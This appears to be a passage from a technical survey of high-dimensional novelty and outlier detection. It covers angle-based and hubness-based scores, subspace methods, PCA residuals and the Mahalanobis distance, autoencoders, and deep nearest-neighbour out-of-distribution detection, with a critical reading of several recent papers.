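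Concentration makes the local outlier factor hard to interpret, since a value of 1.05 may be ordinary in two dimensions and extreme in a thousand. As with plain distances, though, the factor can still rank points well.

### The spread of directions

From a point in the middle of the data, the examples lie in all directions. From a point far outside, they all lie in roughly the same direction. Angle-based outlier detection, which Kriegel and colleagues proposed in 2008, uses this difference. A simple version of the score is

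$$A(p) = \mathrm{Var}_{x, y}\left[\angle(x - p,\ y - p)\right]$$

the variance, over all pairs of examples x and y, of the angle between the lines from p to x and from p to y. A small value suggests novelty.

Four examples lie at the corners of a square, (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). Seen from the centre, four of the six pairs make an angle of 90° and two make 180°, with a standard deviation of 42°. Seen from (10, 0), all six angles are below 13° and their standard deviation is 5°. In the simple version, a point halfway between two clusters looks very normal because it has examples on opposite sides. The original method reduces this problem by giving distant examples less weight.

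Angles also concentrate as the number of dimensions grows, although they were chosen for high-dimensional data because, according to Zimek and colleagues, they are more stable than distances. In the standard example with 100 dimensions, three typical points form a nearly equilateral triangle, so the angles at a normal point are about 60°, with a standard deviation of 4.4°. In 10,000 dimensions, the standard deviation is 0.4°. Angiulli's simulations, with 1,000 points in up to 10,000 dimensions, also show that the spread of angle-based scores shrinks relative to their mean.

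The method also takes a lot of computation, because 10,000 examples form about 50 million pairs to check for every new point. Later versions sample the examples or use random projections to reduce this work.

### Hubs and rarely chosen points

Another approach counts how many examples have the point x among their own k nearest neighbours. A low count, written $N_k(x)$, suggests novelty. With the examples at 1, 2, 3 and 6 and k = 2, the examples at 2 and 3 are each among the two nearest neighbours of three others, the one at 1 is among those of two others, and the one at 6 is among those of none. *Randomized PCA Forest for Unsupervised Outlier Detection* (2025) describes ODIN, a 2004 method that uses this count directly as its score.

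The counts always average k, since every example has k places on its list. In low dimensions, most counts are close to k. In high dimensions, a few points called hubs appear on very many lists, and many others, called antihubs, appear on almost none. In *Hubs in Space*, Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović (2010) measured this change by the skewness of the counts, using 10,000 random points and k = 5. Skewness is zero for a symmetric distribution and positive for one with a long tail of high values.

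| Dimensions d | Skewness of the counts, uniform data | Skewness of the counts, Gaussian data |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 20 | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| 100 | 5.4 | 19.2 |

Hubs form because some points are closer to the centre of the data than others.

1. In the standard example, distances from the origin have a standard deviation of about 0.7, however large d is. Some points are therefore always noticeably closer to the centre than average.
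2. A point close to the centre is closer, on average, to every other point. In 100 dimensions, a point two standard deviations closer to the centre than average has a mean distance of 13.1 to the others, instead of 14.1.
3. This difference of 1.0 is larger than the spread of distances from a single point, which is about 0.85.
4. To be on a list of five out of 10,000, a point must be exceptionally close. Shifting all its distances by more than one standard deviation makes this far more likely.

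Radovanović and colleagues prove that the difference in step 2 grows with d once d is large enough. Angiulli gives a formula for the resulting counts when d is very large. For Gaussian data it becomes

$$N_k(x) \approx n\,\Phi\!\left(\sqrt{\tfrac{3}{2}}\;\Phi^{-1}\!\left(\tfrac{k}{n}\right) - \tfrac{z}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard Gaussian number is below t, and z is the number of standard deviations by which the squared length of x exceeds its average. The table applies the formula to 10,000 examples and k = 5.

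| Squared length of the point | Expected number of lists |
|---|---|
| 3 standard deviations below average | 280 |
| 2 below | 45 |
| 1 below | 4.5 |
| Average | 0.3 |
| 1 above | 0.01 |

A perfectly average point is thus usually on no list, and more than half of all normal points are not on any list either. A detector that flagged every point with a count of zero would raise a false alarm for each of them, and its threshold could not be made stricter because no count is lower than zero. Angiulli finds that the problem already appears in ten dimensions.

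Radovanović and colleagues call antihubs "artificial" outliers, because they look more isolated only because the dimension is high. They show that the gap between the highest and lowest k-nearest-neighbour scores grows with d even in uniform data, where no outliers are expected. They conclude that distance-based detectors need to allow for the dimension to avoid false positives. A fixed threshold does risk these false positives, but a threshold set on held-out normal examples already allows for the dimension, because those examples include antihubs too.

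Hubs are also unusual, since few points lie so close to the centre. In the standard example with 100 dimensions, a new point at the origin would appear in the nearest-neighbour lists of most examples. A detector that flagged very high counts as well as low ones would therefore catch this point, which the classical scores miss.

High dimension does not always produce hubs. Radovanović and colleagues found none in Gaussian data when they compared points by the angle between them at the origin, because no direction is more central than another. Theory also predicts none if the number of points grows without limit while d stays fixed. In 50 real data sets, the skewness of the counts correlated more strongly with the estimated intrinsic dimension (rank correlation 0.80) than with the number of coordinates (0.62). Shuffling the values of each coordinate separately, which destroys the dependence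 between coordinates, usually increased the skewness in high-dimensional data. For recordings of spoken letters with 617 features, it rose from 1.1 to 6.5. Hubs in the real data tended to lie near the centres of clusters.

Angiulli's own score avoids the ties at zero by letting the neighbour lists grow. The score is the list length, as a share of all the examples, at which a point first appears on a chosen share ρ of the lists. For the examples at 1, 2, 3 and 6, the example at 2 appears on two lists when each holds one neighbour, but the example at 6 doesn't appear on at least two until each holds three. For high-dimensional Gaussian data with ρ = 1%, the score is about 3% for a typical point and 43% for a point with a squared length 3 standard deviations above average.

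Angiulli proves that this score does not concentrate, however many dimensions there are. But his formulas show that for a single cluster with independent coordinates, it increases with the squared length, as the k-nearest-neighbour distance does. Both scores therefore rank points in the same order when d is large, and a detector whose threshold is set on held-out examples would flag the same points with either. The score has a clearer advantage when there are several clusters. If they are equally large and differ only in position and scale, it finds the same number of outliers in each, while a plain distance finds more in the most spread-out cluster.

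### Comparing local dimensions

The local intrinsic dimension around a point tends to rise when the point moves off the manifold of normal data. von Brünken, Houle and Zimek (2015), in *Intrinsic Dimensional Outlier Detection in High-Dimensional Data*, turn this into a score called IDOS. It has the same form as the local outlier factor but replaces distances with estimated dimensions:

$$\mathrm{IDOS}(q) = \frac{\hat{m}(q)}{|N(q)|} \sum_{p \in N(q)} \frac{1}{\hat{m}(p)}$$

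where $\hat{m}$ is the maximum-likelihood estimate of local dimension and N(q) is a set of neighbours. If the estimate is 12 at the new point and 4, 5 and 6 at its neighbours, the score is 2.5. If it is 5 at the new point, the score is 1.03.

They tested IDOS on four data sets with outliers they constructed, for example by joining pieces of music from different groups. They compared it with the local outlier factor, a faster version of the angle-based method, and SOD, which looks for outliers in subspaces.

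| Data | Coordinates | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs of objects | 612 | The angle-based method did very well; IDOS was about level with the local outlier factor |
| Music | 1,380 | IDOS was best with the largest neighbourhoods; the angle-based method was barely better than chance |
| Product reviews | 10,000 | IDOS put the most true outliers at the top; SOD was comparable over the whole ranking |
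| News articles | 107,756 | IDOS had 581 of the 720 outliers among its top 720; the local outlier factor had far fewer |

The number of coordinates does not explain these results. In the photographs, the estimated dimensions of normal and novel points hardly overlapped, which should have suited IDOS. But each object had only 72 normal photographs, too few to estimate local dimension well. On the news articles, the best result used neighbourhoods of 5,000 examples and an angle-based distance. Von Brünken and colleagues had the outliers' labels available for comparison when they chose the settings. A user with no labelled novelties would have to rely on their general advice to keep the neighbourhood below 5% of the data and smaller than the clusters.

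The same ratio of distances implies a larger difference in density where the local dimension is higher. If local dimension varies across the data, a single threshold on the local outlier factor is therefore stricter in some parts than in others. *Dimensionality-Aware Outlier Detection* (2024) addresses this problem with a score that combines neighbour distances with estimates of local dimension.

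### A limit shared by the full-space scores

All the scores so far use Euclidean distances and angles in the full space, so they share a limit when the data follow a standard Gaussian distribution. Rotating a new point about the origin doesn't change its average score, because rotation leaves the distribution, distances and angles unchanged. The average score can therefore depend only on the point's distance from the origin.

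This matters for the novel point with a value of 4 in its first coordinate and ordinary values in the rest. A rotation can spread the unusual value over all 100 coordinates, so that the point looks ordinary in each. These scores do not distinguish the point before the rotation from the point after it. Apart from chance variation in the sample, none of these scores can do better than the exact density, which misses 76% of such points at a 5% false-alarm rate. A detector can improve on this only by treating some coordinates or directions differently from others.

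### Choosing coordinates

Subspace methods look for novelty in subsets of the coordinates. The simplest is feature bagging, which computes an ordinary score such as the local outlier factor in several random subsets and combines the results. Averaging the results can dilute a single odd coordinate almost exactly as the full space does. In the standard example, the average squared length over many random subsets of ten coordinates approaches a tenth of the full squared length, because every coordinate appears equally often.

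SOD, which Kriegel and colleagues introduced in 2009, chooses coordinates separately for each point.

1. Find a reference set of examples similar to the point.
2. Select the coordinates in which the reference set varies little.
3. Measure how far the point lies from the mean of the reference set in those coordinates, and adjust for their number.

Suppose the reference set is (2, 7, 5.0), (5, 1, 5.1) and (8, 4, 4.9), and the new point is (5, 4, 6). The new point is 3.1 from its nearest example, while the two closest examples are 4.2 apart, so it doesn't look unusual by distance. But the third coordinate is the only one that is nearly constant in the reference set, and the new point is 1.0 from the mean in that coordinate, while no example is more than 0.1 away. SOD would catch this difference. If normal points vary in the first 20 coordinates and are zero in the other 80, SOD would also easily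 catch a point with a 1 in the 21st coordinate, which the k-nearest-neighbour score usually misses.

The first step is difficult because finding similar examples requires a distance, which irrelevant coordinates can distort. Zimek and colleagues call this a vicious circle, because choosing the right coordinates requires the right neighbours, and finding those neighbours requires the right coordinates. To reduce the problem, SOD uses shared-neighbour similarity, which measures how much two points' lists of nearest neighbours overlap. For example, two lists of 100 with 60 examples in common have a similarity of 0.6. This measure uses only the ranking of distances, which can remain informative after their values have concentrated. Hubs weaken the method, because two unrelated points can share many neighbours if both lists are full of hubs.

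HiCS, which Keller and colleagues proposed in 2012, chooses subsets of coordinates before it scores any point. It selects the subsets whose coordinates depend most strongly on one another, which it measures by comparing their observed joint distribution with the one they would have if they were independent. It then adds up each point's local outlier factors from those subsets. Suppose two measurements, such as the temperatures at either end of a short pipe, are standard Gaussians with a correlation of 0.99. A point with values of 1.5 and −1.5 is unremarkable in each coordinate. But the difference between the two measurements has a standard deviation of 0.14, so this point's difference of 3 is 21 standard deviations from the mean.

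HiCS is not designed for the point with a single value of 4 among independent coordinates, because no dependence identifies the subset containing that value. SOD selects only original coordinates, so it misses tilted directions such as this difference. Other methods fit a linear model to a point's neighbours and measure the point's distance from that model.

### The cost of searching many subsets

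The number of subsets is an obstacle, since d coordinates have $2^d$ of them, or about $1.3 \times 10^{30}$ for d = 100. Even the pairs and triples number 4,950 and 161,700. Programs that search for clusters in subspaces often save time by starting with single coordinates and extending only the promising ones. This works if every part of an interesting subset is also interesting. Zimek and colleagues note that no meaningful criterion for outliers is known to have this property. The two pipe temperatures, for example, are unusual together, but neither is unusual alone.

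Larger subsets of coordinates also produce more empty cells. Suppose each axis is divided into ten intervals with equal numbers of examples, and the coordinates are independent. With 10,000 examples, a cell defined by three coordinates holds 10 on average, so an empty cell is surprising. With four coordinates, the average falls to one, and about 37% of the cells are empty by chance.

The other objection is that, for any point, a search through enough subsets will find one in which it looks unusual. A Gaussian coordinate is more than three standard deviations from its mean with probability 0.27%. Zimek and colleagues calculate that the share of normal points this extreme in at least one coordinate is about 3% in 10 dimensions, 24% in 100, and over 93% in 1,000. They recommend choosing a few subsets without looking at the point being tested.

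Another solution is to set the threshold using held-out normal points. If the detector scores both held-out and new points by their most extreme result over all subsets, the threshold accounts for the search. The false-alarm rate then stays at the chosen level, but the threshold rises with the number of subsets. The table shows how large one unusual coordinate has to be to exceed the threshold in the standard example at a 5% false-alarm rate.

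| Dimensions d | For certain detection by the largest coordinate | For an even chance of detection by squared length |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 5.1 |
| 1,000 | 4.1 | 8.7 |

The threshold for searching single coordinates grows slowly, like the square root of ln d. But in 100 dimensions, this search misses about half of the points that are shifted by 1 in every coordinate, while a test based on squared length detects nearly all of them. Searching larger subsets of coordinates would detect more kinds of novelty, but the number of subsets grows so quickly that the threshold for each one has to rise.

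### Making scores comparable

A detector that combines scores from different subsets of coordinates also has to put them on the same scale. In the standard example, squared lengths average 10 in ten coordinates and 100 in a hundred, so 30 is extreme in ten coordinates but 110 is ordinary in a hundred. A method that took the largest unscaled score would almost always choose the subset with the most coordinates.

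Dividing by the number of coordinates corrects the mean but not the spread. A squared length of 1.3 per coordinate is 0.7 standard deviations above average in ten dimensions and 2.1 in a hundred. Zimek and colleagues criticise SOD's adjustment as too simple, and HiCS for adding local outlier factors from coordinate subsets of different sizes without adjusting them. Some methods avoid the problem by fixing the number of coordinates in advance. Others widen the neighbourhood as that number grows, or convert each score into an estimated probability.

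Scores from different subsets can also be put on a common scale by replacing each one with its rank among the scores of held-out normal examples for the same subset. But ranks are coarse. With 999 held-out examples, a normal point has a 1 in 1,000 chance of taking the top rank in any one subset. Across all 4,950 pairs of 100 coordinates, it would take the top rank in about five on average. A top rank in a few pairs would therefore not suggest that a point is novel, and identifying a more extreme score would require far more examples or a model of the tail of the score distribution. The combined score then needs its own threshold, set on examples that were not used to build the ranks.

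### Nearest neighbours in learned features

The scores above take the coordinates as given, but a neural network can learn coordinates in which distances are more useful. Sun, Ming, Zhu and Li introduced deep nearest-neighbour detection in 2022. They pass each training image through a trained classifier, take its features (the list of numbers from the layer before the final decision), and rescale the list to length 1. The score of a new image is the distance from its rescaled list to that of the k-th nearest training image. On ImageNet, at a 5% false-alarm rate, they reported that the share of novel images missed was 24.77 percentage points lower than with a method that models the features with their mean and covariance.

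The detector achieves this gain with the classical score, without a new remedy for distance concentration. The network has already brought images of the same class close together, so a nearest-neighbour search can work well. Rescaling the features to length 1 discards their original lengths, so the detector cannot recognise a point that is novel only in length. For example, (3, 4) and (6, 8) both become (0.6, 0.8).

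Ghosal, Sun and Li later added a subspace method to this approach. During training, their network scores each class using only the features most relevant to it, which encourages the network to represent each class with a small part of its features. On CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs, they reported an average miss rate for novel inputs 15.96 percentage points lower than that of the best earlier distance-based method at the same false-alarm rate.

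This largely avoids searching many subsets of features for one in which a new point looks odd, because training on the known classes determines which features matter. But a novel image may not differ in the features that distinguish the known classes. If a network learns to tell cats from dogs by their ears, its features may carry little information about an unfamiliar background.

The classical scores are still useful alongside the newer ones. According to *Dimensionality-Aware Outlier Detection*, large comparisons involving local anomalies have repeatedly found the local outlier factor and the k-nearest-neighbour distance among the best methods or recommended them as baselines. But such comparisons average over data sets with different kinds of outlier, so a method can perform best overall and still miss the kind that matters in a particular application. Recent simulations that vary the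 dimension are often modest in scale. For example, the highest-dimensional test of lookout in 2026 used 20 coordinates.

Avoiding distances does not remove the difficulty either. Angiulli also tested isolation forests, a popular method that cuts the data at random values of single coordinates and counts the cuts needed to separate a point from the rest. Points far from the centre received higher scores in ten dimensions, but in 10,000 dimensions the scores were almost unrelated to distance from the centre. Each cut uses only one coordinate, so a point that is slightly unusual in all of them is no easier to separate than a typical point.

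## Reducing the dimension before looking for novelty

When neighbours and densities are hard to estimate in 1,000 dimensions, an obvious response is to describe each point with fewer numbers first. A detector that works on 10 or 20 coordinates needs fewer examples to learn, and near and far neighbours are easier to tell apart. Estimates of intrinsic dimension suggest how many coordinates to keep. These benefits concern only the normal examples, however. Detection also requires novel points to look unusual in the remaining coordinates, which no amount of normal data can confirm.

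### Principal components

Principal component analysis is the most common way to reduce the dimension. It subtracts the mean μ from every example and finds the direction in which the examples vary most. It then finds the direction of greatest variance at right angles to the first, and so on until it has d directions. These are the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix, and the variances along them, $\lambda_1 \ge \lambda_2 \ge \dots \ge \lambda_d$, are its eigenvalues. The user keeps the first q directions, often as many as are needed to hold 95% or 99% of the total variance, and drops the rest.

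Suppose the normal examples are Gaussian with mean zero and variances of 100, 1 and 0.01 along three directions. The first two directions hold 99.99% of the variance, so almost any variance-based rule would drop the third. A novel point at (0, 0, 1) is 10 standard deviations from the mean along the third direction. After the projection it is at (0, 0), the mean, where the density of normal examples is highest.

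In this case the reduction does harm, because a nearest-neighbour detector would have caught the novel point without it. With 10,000 examples in the original three dimensions, the novel point is about 0.8 from its nearest example, while a typical normal point is about 0.1 from its own.

If normal examples vary little along a direction, even a small departure along it is strong evidence of novelty. Principal component analysis drops these directions because they account for the least variance in the normal data. For the two pipe temperatures with a correlation of 0.99, the first component is essentially their average and holds 99.5% of the variance. The readings 1.5 and −1.5 average to zero, so keeping only that component hides a difference of 21 standard deviations. Reduction works much better if the expected fault pushes both temperatures far above their usual range, since the average then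 shows it clearly.

### The residual and the Mahalanobis distance

The repair is to score the dropped part as well. If $z_j$ is the coordinate of x − μ along direction j, the two scores are

$$T(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{q} \frac{z_j^2}{\lambda_j}, \qquad R(x) = \sum_{j=q+1}^{d} z_j^2$$

T measures how extreme the point is within the kept directions, and R is the squared length of the residual, the part the projection loses. The detector flags a point if either score exceeds its threshold. Setting each threshold for a false-alarm rate of α/2 keeps the combined rate at or below α.

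The residual is very effective when normal points don't vary at all in the dropped directions. In the earlier example with 20 varying coordinates and 80 that are always zero, a nearest-neighbour detector had an even chance of flagging a point only when its 21st coordinate reached about 2.3. The residual of every normal point is zero, so any nonzero residual identifies a novel point. If the 80 coordinates instead contain noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, a departure in one of them has to reach about 0.5, or five standard deviations, for an even chance of detection at a 5% false-alarm rate. This is because the residual adds up the noise from all 80 directions, which dilutes a departure in any one of them, just as the full squared length does.

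The Mahalanobis distance combines both parts in one score. Its square is

$$M(x) = (x - \mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (x - \mu) = \sum_{j=1}^{d} \frac{z_j^2}{\lambda_j}$$

where Σ is the covariance matrix. Rescaling the data by their covariance and measuring ordinary distance from the mean gives the same result. For Gaussian data, the Mahalanobis distance ranks points exactly as the true density does. The residual score is closely related to it: replacing all the dropped variances in M with their average $\bar\lambda$ gives $T + R/\bar\lambda$.

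The table shows these scores for the three-direction example, with q = 2. The last column adds 1 to every variance before dividing, a common precaution called shrinkage.

| Point | T | R | M | M with shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 1, 0.1), typical | 2 | 0.01 | 3 | 1.5 |
| (60, 0, 0) | 36 | 0 | 36 | 35.6 |
| (0, 0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 100 | 0.99 |
| Threshold for 5% false alarms | 6.0 | 0.038 | 7.8 | 4.6 |

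T misses the last point and R misses the one before it, while M catches both. With this much shrinkage, M misses the last point again.

Users still shrink the variances because principal component analysis underestimates the smallest ones. It picks the directions in which the examples happen to vary least, so the variances it finds there are too low, and dividing by them exaggerates harmless differences. In a direction fixed beforehand, 10,000 examples would give the variance to within about 1.4%, however small it is. The table shows the exaggeration for the standard example with 1,000 dimensions, where every true variance is 1 and a normal point should score 1,000 on average.

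| Examples n | Smallest estimated variance | Average M of a new normal point | Strength of a novel signal, relative to known variances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.47 | 1,110 | 95% |
| 2,000 | 0.09 | 2,000 | 71% |
| 1,100 | 0.002 | 11,000 | 30% |

The last column shows how much a given displacement adds to the score, relative to the spread of normal scores. It falls roughly as $\sqrt{1 - d/n}$. Setting the threshold on held-out examples corrects for the inflated average score but not for this fall. If there are no more examples than dimensions, the estimated variance is zero in some directions, so the Mahalanobis distance is undefined without shrinkage or dimension reduction.

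Pooling the dropped variances, as the residual score does, avoids most of this noise but loses sensitivity when the dropped variances differ. If two dropped directions have variances of 0.01 and 0.0001, a displacement of 0.1 along the second is 10 standard deviations but adds only 0.01 to R, less than the spread of R among normal points.

### Random projection

Random projection chooses m directions at random, without using the data, and rescales the result so that distances stay the same on average. The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma guarantees that all distances among n points can change little if m is large enough, and the required m grows only with ln n, not with d. However, the constants are large, and a standard version of the lemma requires about 7,900 dimensions to keep every squared distance among 10,000 points within 10% of its original value.

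A projection that preserves distances also preserves their concentration. A cruder projection can increase the contrast between distances, but the increase comes from random error and carries no information about which points are novel. Projecting the standard example from 1,000 dimensions onto 100 random ones gives the standard example in 100 dimensions, apart from scale, and raises the ratio of farthest to nearest distance from 1.2 to 1.6.

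Random projection makes detection harder. Projecting from $d = 1{,}000$ to $m = 100$ dimensions keeps about a tenth of a displacement's squared length before rescaling, while the standard deviation of normal points' squared lengths falls only from 45 to 14. Measured in standard deviations, every signal shrinks to about $\sqrt{m/d}$ of its original size, or 0.32 here. A shift of 1 in every coordinate falls from 22 standard deviations to 7, which is still easy to detect, but a single odd coordinate becomes even harder to find.

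Unlike principal component analysis, random projection does not systematically remove the directions in which normal points vary little. If normal points vary in only 20 of 1,000 directions, they still vary in only 20 after projection onto 100 random ones, so a residual score can use the other 80. Random projection mainly saves computing time, because the intrinsic dimension is still 20 and close neighbours are as hard to find as before.

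### Reconstruction by an autoencoder

An autoencoder reconstructs each point from its code, the q numbers in the network's narrow layer. Users often score novelty by the reconstruction error, which is the average squared difference between the d original coordinates and their reconstructions. They expect a network trained only on normal examples to reconstruct novel ones badly.

A linear autoencoder trained to the best possible fit keeps the same q-dimensional subspace as principal component analysis. Its reconstruction error is therefore R/d, and it misses the same points as R. Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*, prove that these points can be arbitrarily far from the data. The autoencoder reproduces every point in the kept subspace exactly, with zero error, and the subspace extends without limit. In the three-direction example, (1000, 0, 0)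 is 100 standard deviations from the mean but has a lower error than almost every normal point.

Nonlinear networks can fail in the same way. Bouman and Heskes give the example of normal points on the diagonal of a plane, where both coordinates are equal. A small network with ReLU units, which leave positive values unchanged and set negative ones to zero, can learn to reconstruct these points perfectly. It also reconstructs points much farther out on the same diagonal. They report similar behaviour in networks trained on small two-dimensional data sets of Gaussian clusters or a noisy parabola. An autoencoder can also reconstruct points in the gap between two clusters if its learned surface runs straight from one to the other.

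The proof shows that these points exist, but not how often real faults produce them. An accidental fault would have to lie on a q-dimensional surface in a space of much higher dimension, which may be rare when q is small. An attacker who knows the network can search for such points.

Several researchers have added a score for the code, such as its Mahalanobis distance from the normal codes. Bouman and Heskes object that a novel point can have a code close to those of normal points. This is a serious objection to scoring the code alone, but less so to using both scores. If the decoder, the part of the network that turns codes back into points, stretches distances by at most a factor L, then the distance from a new point to an example is at most the sum of

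- the length of the new point's reconstruction error,
- L times the distance between the two codes, and
- the length of the example's own reconstruction error.

A point far from every example must therefore have a large error or an unusual code. The protection is weak if L is large, because points with nearly identical codes can then be far apart.

### What a classifier discards

Deep nearest-neighbour detection uses classifier features, which are already a reduced form of the data because the network needs to keep only what separates its training classes. Yang, Kar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond the Class Subspace* that the network therefore misses many changes, particularly if all its training images come from one domain, such as microscope slides or satellite photographs.

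They illustrate the idea with a linear model. An input is x = ya + s, where the label y is 1 or −1, a is the direction that separates the two classes, and s is variation independent of the label. The model computes features z = Ax and predicts the label from $w^\top z$. Training minimises

$$\mathrm{E}\left[\ln\left(1 + e^{-y\, w^\top A x}\right)\right] + \frac{c}{2}\left(\lVert w \rVert^2 + \lVert A \rVert^2\right)$$

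where the second term penalises large weights. Yang and colleagues reason that anything in A at right angles to a adds to the penalty without helping to predict the label, so training removes it. If a novel input differs from a normal one only at right angles to a, both then have the same features. No score computed from the features can tell them apart.

The reasoning needs a stronger assumption than the independence of s and y. Suppose a = (1, 0) and s = (t, t), with the same random t in both coordinates. The second coordinate alone carries no information about the label, but subtracting it from the first removes the noise, so a good classifier uses both. Training still keeps one direction, though not always a, because the prediction depends on x only through the single direction $A^\top w$ and the penalty removes everything else from A.

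### The distance-failure theorem

For deep networks, Yang and colleagues split the features into a class subspace, which holds most of the variance, and everything outside it. The means of C classes span at most C − 1 directions, so a network with 2,048 features and seven classes may use little more than six of them. The theorem says that nearest-neighbour scores of normal and novel images differ by at most about

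$$\varepsilon + 4\tau^2$$

where ε measures how much the two groups differ inside the class subspace, and τ² limits the average squared length of the part outside it. The difference is the average amount by which one would have to move the scores of one group to match those of the other. The proof first shows that ignoring the part outside changes distances only slightly, and then uses the similarity inside the subspace. It needs τ to be small for novel images too, so it assumes that the network suppresses their unusual part as well.

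The bound is wrong as stated. Suppose both groups look the same inside the class subspace, with so many examples that neighbours there are almost at distance zero. Outside the subspace, normal features are zero and novel ones have length 0.1. Then ε = 0 and τ = 0.1, so the bound is 0.04, but the scores differ by 0.1. The error comes from applying a limit on squared distances to the distances themselves. The first step of the proof supports a bound proportional to τ, which also goes to zero but more slowly.

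More importantly, close scores don't necessarily mean poor detection. In the same example, every novel image scores 0.1 and every normal image scores zero, so a threshold of 0.05 separates them perfectly. Dividing all the features and the threshold by 1,000 would make the scores 1,000 times closer without changing any decision. Detection is poor only if the difference between novel and normal scores is small compared with the spread of normal scores, and the theorem does not compare the two.

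Yang and colleagues extend the argument to the Mahalanobis distance, reasoning that shrinkage limits how much a suppressed direction can contribute. How tight that limit is depends on the amount of shrinkage. In the three-direction example, adding 1 to each variance hides the novel point, but adding 0.01 leaves it with a score of 50, far above the threshold. Their own measurements suggest that some signal remains outside the class subspace, where novel images had longer features, on average, than normal ones in 38 of 40 trials with ordinary training.

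### Experiments with eight image collections

To test the theory, Yang and colleagues trained a standard image network, ResNet-50, on each of eight collections: colon tissue, kidney tissue, satellite images, clothing, food, rocks, yoga poses and rubbish. They withheld about a third of the classes in each as novelties from the same domain. Novelties from other domains included digits, textures and chest X-rays. For six collections, the features' variance was spread over about as many directions as there were classes. The colon network, for example, effectively used 5.2 of its 2,048 dimensions.

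They also tried to restore the missing directions during training. They used a second network, DINOv2, which had already learned from varied images without class labels. They took its features, removed the directions that separate the known classes, and trained the ResNet to predict what remained while it learned to classify. DINOv2 is not needed after training.

The table gives the average false-alarm rate when the threshold is low enough to catch 95% of novel images. Random scores would give 95%. ViM combines the classifier's outputs with the length of a residual.

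| Score | Other domains, ordinary training | Other domains, guided training | Same domain, ordinary training | Same domain, guided training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 35.0% | 22.7% | 70.3% | 68.4% |
| Mahalanobis | 25.6% | 13.9% | 70.1% | 59.1% |
| ViM | 26.4% | 15.7% | 70.1% | 60.7% |

With a Mahalanobis score, DINOv2's own features gave a false-alarm rate of 1.1% for other domains but 81% for new classes in the same domain. For colon tissue, the two rates were 0.35% and 100%. A change of domain is therefore easy to detect with these features, while a new class in the same domain is almost impossible to detect. Using a network trained on ImageNet, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Bank Enhancement for Distance-based Out-of-Distribution Detection*, also found that new classes from a familiar domain are harder to detect, because their features stay close to the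 training data.

Guided training helped on average, but the results for individual collections only partly support the proposed explanation. The Mahalanobis score became slightly worse on other domains for yoga poses and rubbish, although Yang and colleagues write that distance-based scores benefit uniformly. The yoga network's features had spread from an effective 4.5 dimensions to 47, which under that explanation should have helped a great deal. Results also varied widely between trials. For rubbish, the false-alarm rate after guided training averaged 18%, with a standard deviation of 34 percentage points.

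The degree of collapse also doesn't predict which collections are difficult. The kidney network's features had collapsed to about as many dimensions as classes, yet its Mahalanobis score gave only 3.7% false alarms on other domains, compared with 32% for the nearest-neighbour score. Dividing by the small variances therefore seems to have recovered much of the suppressed signal. The rock network's features had collapsed least, but its Mahalanobis score gave 47% false alarms. It had 1,245 training images for 2,048 features, so at least 800 estimated variances were zero before shrinkage. Estimation noise cannot be the whole explanation, because the nearest-neighbour score doesn't use variances and did even worse on rocks. Eight collections that differ in size, resolution and subject are too few to separate these causes.

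### Tighter classes and earlier layers

Ray (2026), in *Don't Collapse Your Features*, tested a more direct way of compressing features, a training penalty called CenterLoss that pulls each image's features towards the mean of its class. With the penalty, a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 classified images slightly more accurately (93.4% instead of 93.1%) but detected novelty slightly worse. The probability that a novel image scored higher than a normal one, averaged over three kinds of novelty, fell from 0.948 to 0.937.

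Ray also combined features from an early layer, which respond to texture and colour, with those from the last layer. This raised the same average from 0.927, with the last layer alone, to 0.937. The early layer helped with photographs of house numbers and with random noise, but not with new classes of object (0.896 with it, 0.897 without). We would expect this if the last layer discards texture but keeps most of what matters for recognising objects.

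Both differences are too small to be convincing, given that each comparison used one training run per version. When Ray repeated the version with CenterLoss and both layers five times, the average had a standard deviation of 0.0085. The difference between two single runs would then typically vary by about 0.012, which is as large as the reported effect of CenterLoss. All the experiments used CIFAR-10 as the normal data.

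The claim that multi-scale Mahalanobis scores beat other methods is weaker still. The full system feeds the Mahalanobis distance and two other measures into a small network trained on 5,000 house-number images and on random noise. These are also two of the three kinds of novelty in the test, so although the test images were different, the system did not learn from normal examples only. The plain Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour scores in the comparison had no such training, and they used a network with only 87% accuracy.

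### Choosing what to leave unseen

The choice of reduction determines in advance which kinds of novelty the detector will miss. For a linear projection, the user can specify these exactly, because two points that differ only in the dropped directions get the same score unless a residual score covers those directions. A practical test is to alter normal examples in ways that would matter in the application and check whether their scores change. Held-out normal examples cannot replace this test because they reveal only false alarms.

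Running several detectors on different reductions covers more kinds of novelty. For instance, one detector could use DINOv2's features to detect a change of domain while another uses a classifier's features to detect new classes. But each detector can raise false alarms, so each needs a stricter threshold to keep the overall false-alarm rate within the permitted limit.

When a neural network reduces the dimension, even the user who chose it may not know which novelties it hides. Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues (2025), in *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data*, trained the same classifier repeatedly on simulated radar images with heavy noise added, changing only the random starting weights. They applied deep nearest-neighbour detection to four of the trained networks, with thresholds meant to give 1% false alarms. All four networks flagged all 14,400 unrelated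 photographs and noise images. But on the same 1,345 simulated radar images without the added noise, they flagged 48%, 66%, 91% and 92%.

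## How many examples a tight boundary needs

A detector's threshold draws a boundary around the points it accepts, whatever coordinates and score the detector uses. The boundary can be judged by its coverage, which is the share of new normal examples that fall inside it, and its tightness, which is how little volume it encloses beyond the region where normal examples occur. In high dimensions, a few thousand examples can be enough for good coverage, but a tight boundary needs more than anyone could collect.

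### Coverage and tightness

As *On Volume Minimization in Conformal Regression* (2025) points out, a set that contains every possible value always meets the coverage condition, so the size of the set has to count as well. A boundary that accepts only exact copies of the examples has no volume, but if the coordinates are continuous, it also has no coverage.

Gao, Shan and colleagues (2025) combine the two aims in *Computing High-dimensional Confidence Sets for Arbitrary Distributions* by looking for the smallest-volume set with at least the chosen coverage. The ideal set is the region where the density exceeds some level, but the number of examples needed to find it by estimating the density grows exponentially with d. They therefore compare a boundary with the best one of a simple shape, such as a ball.

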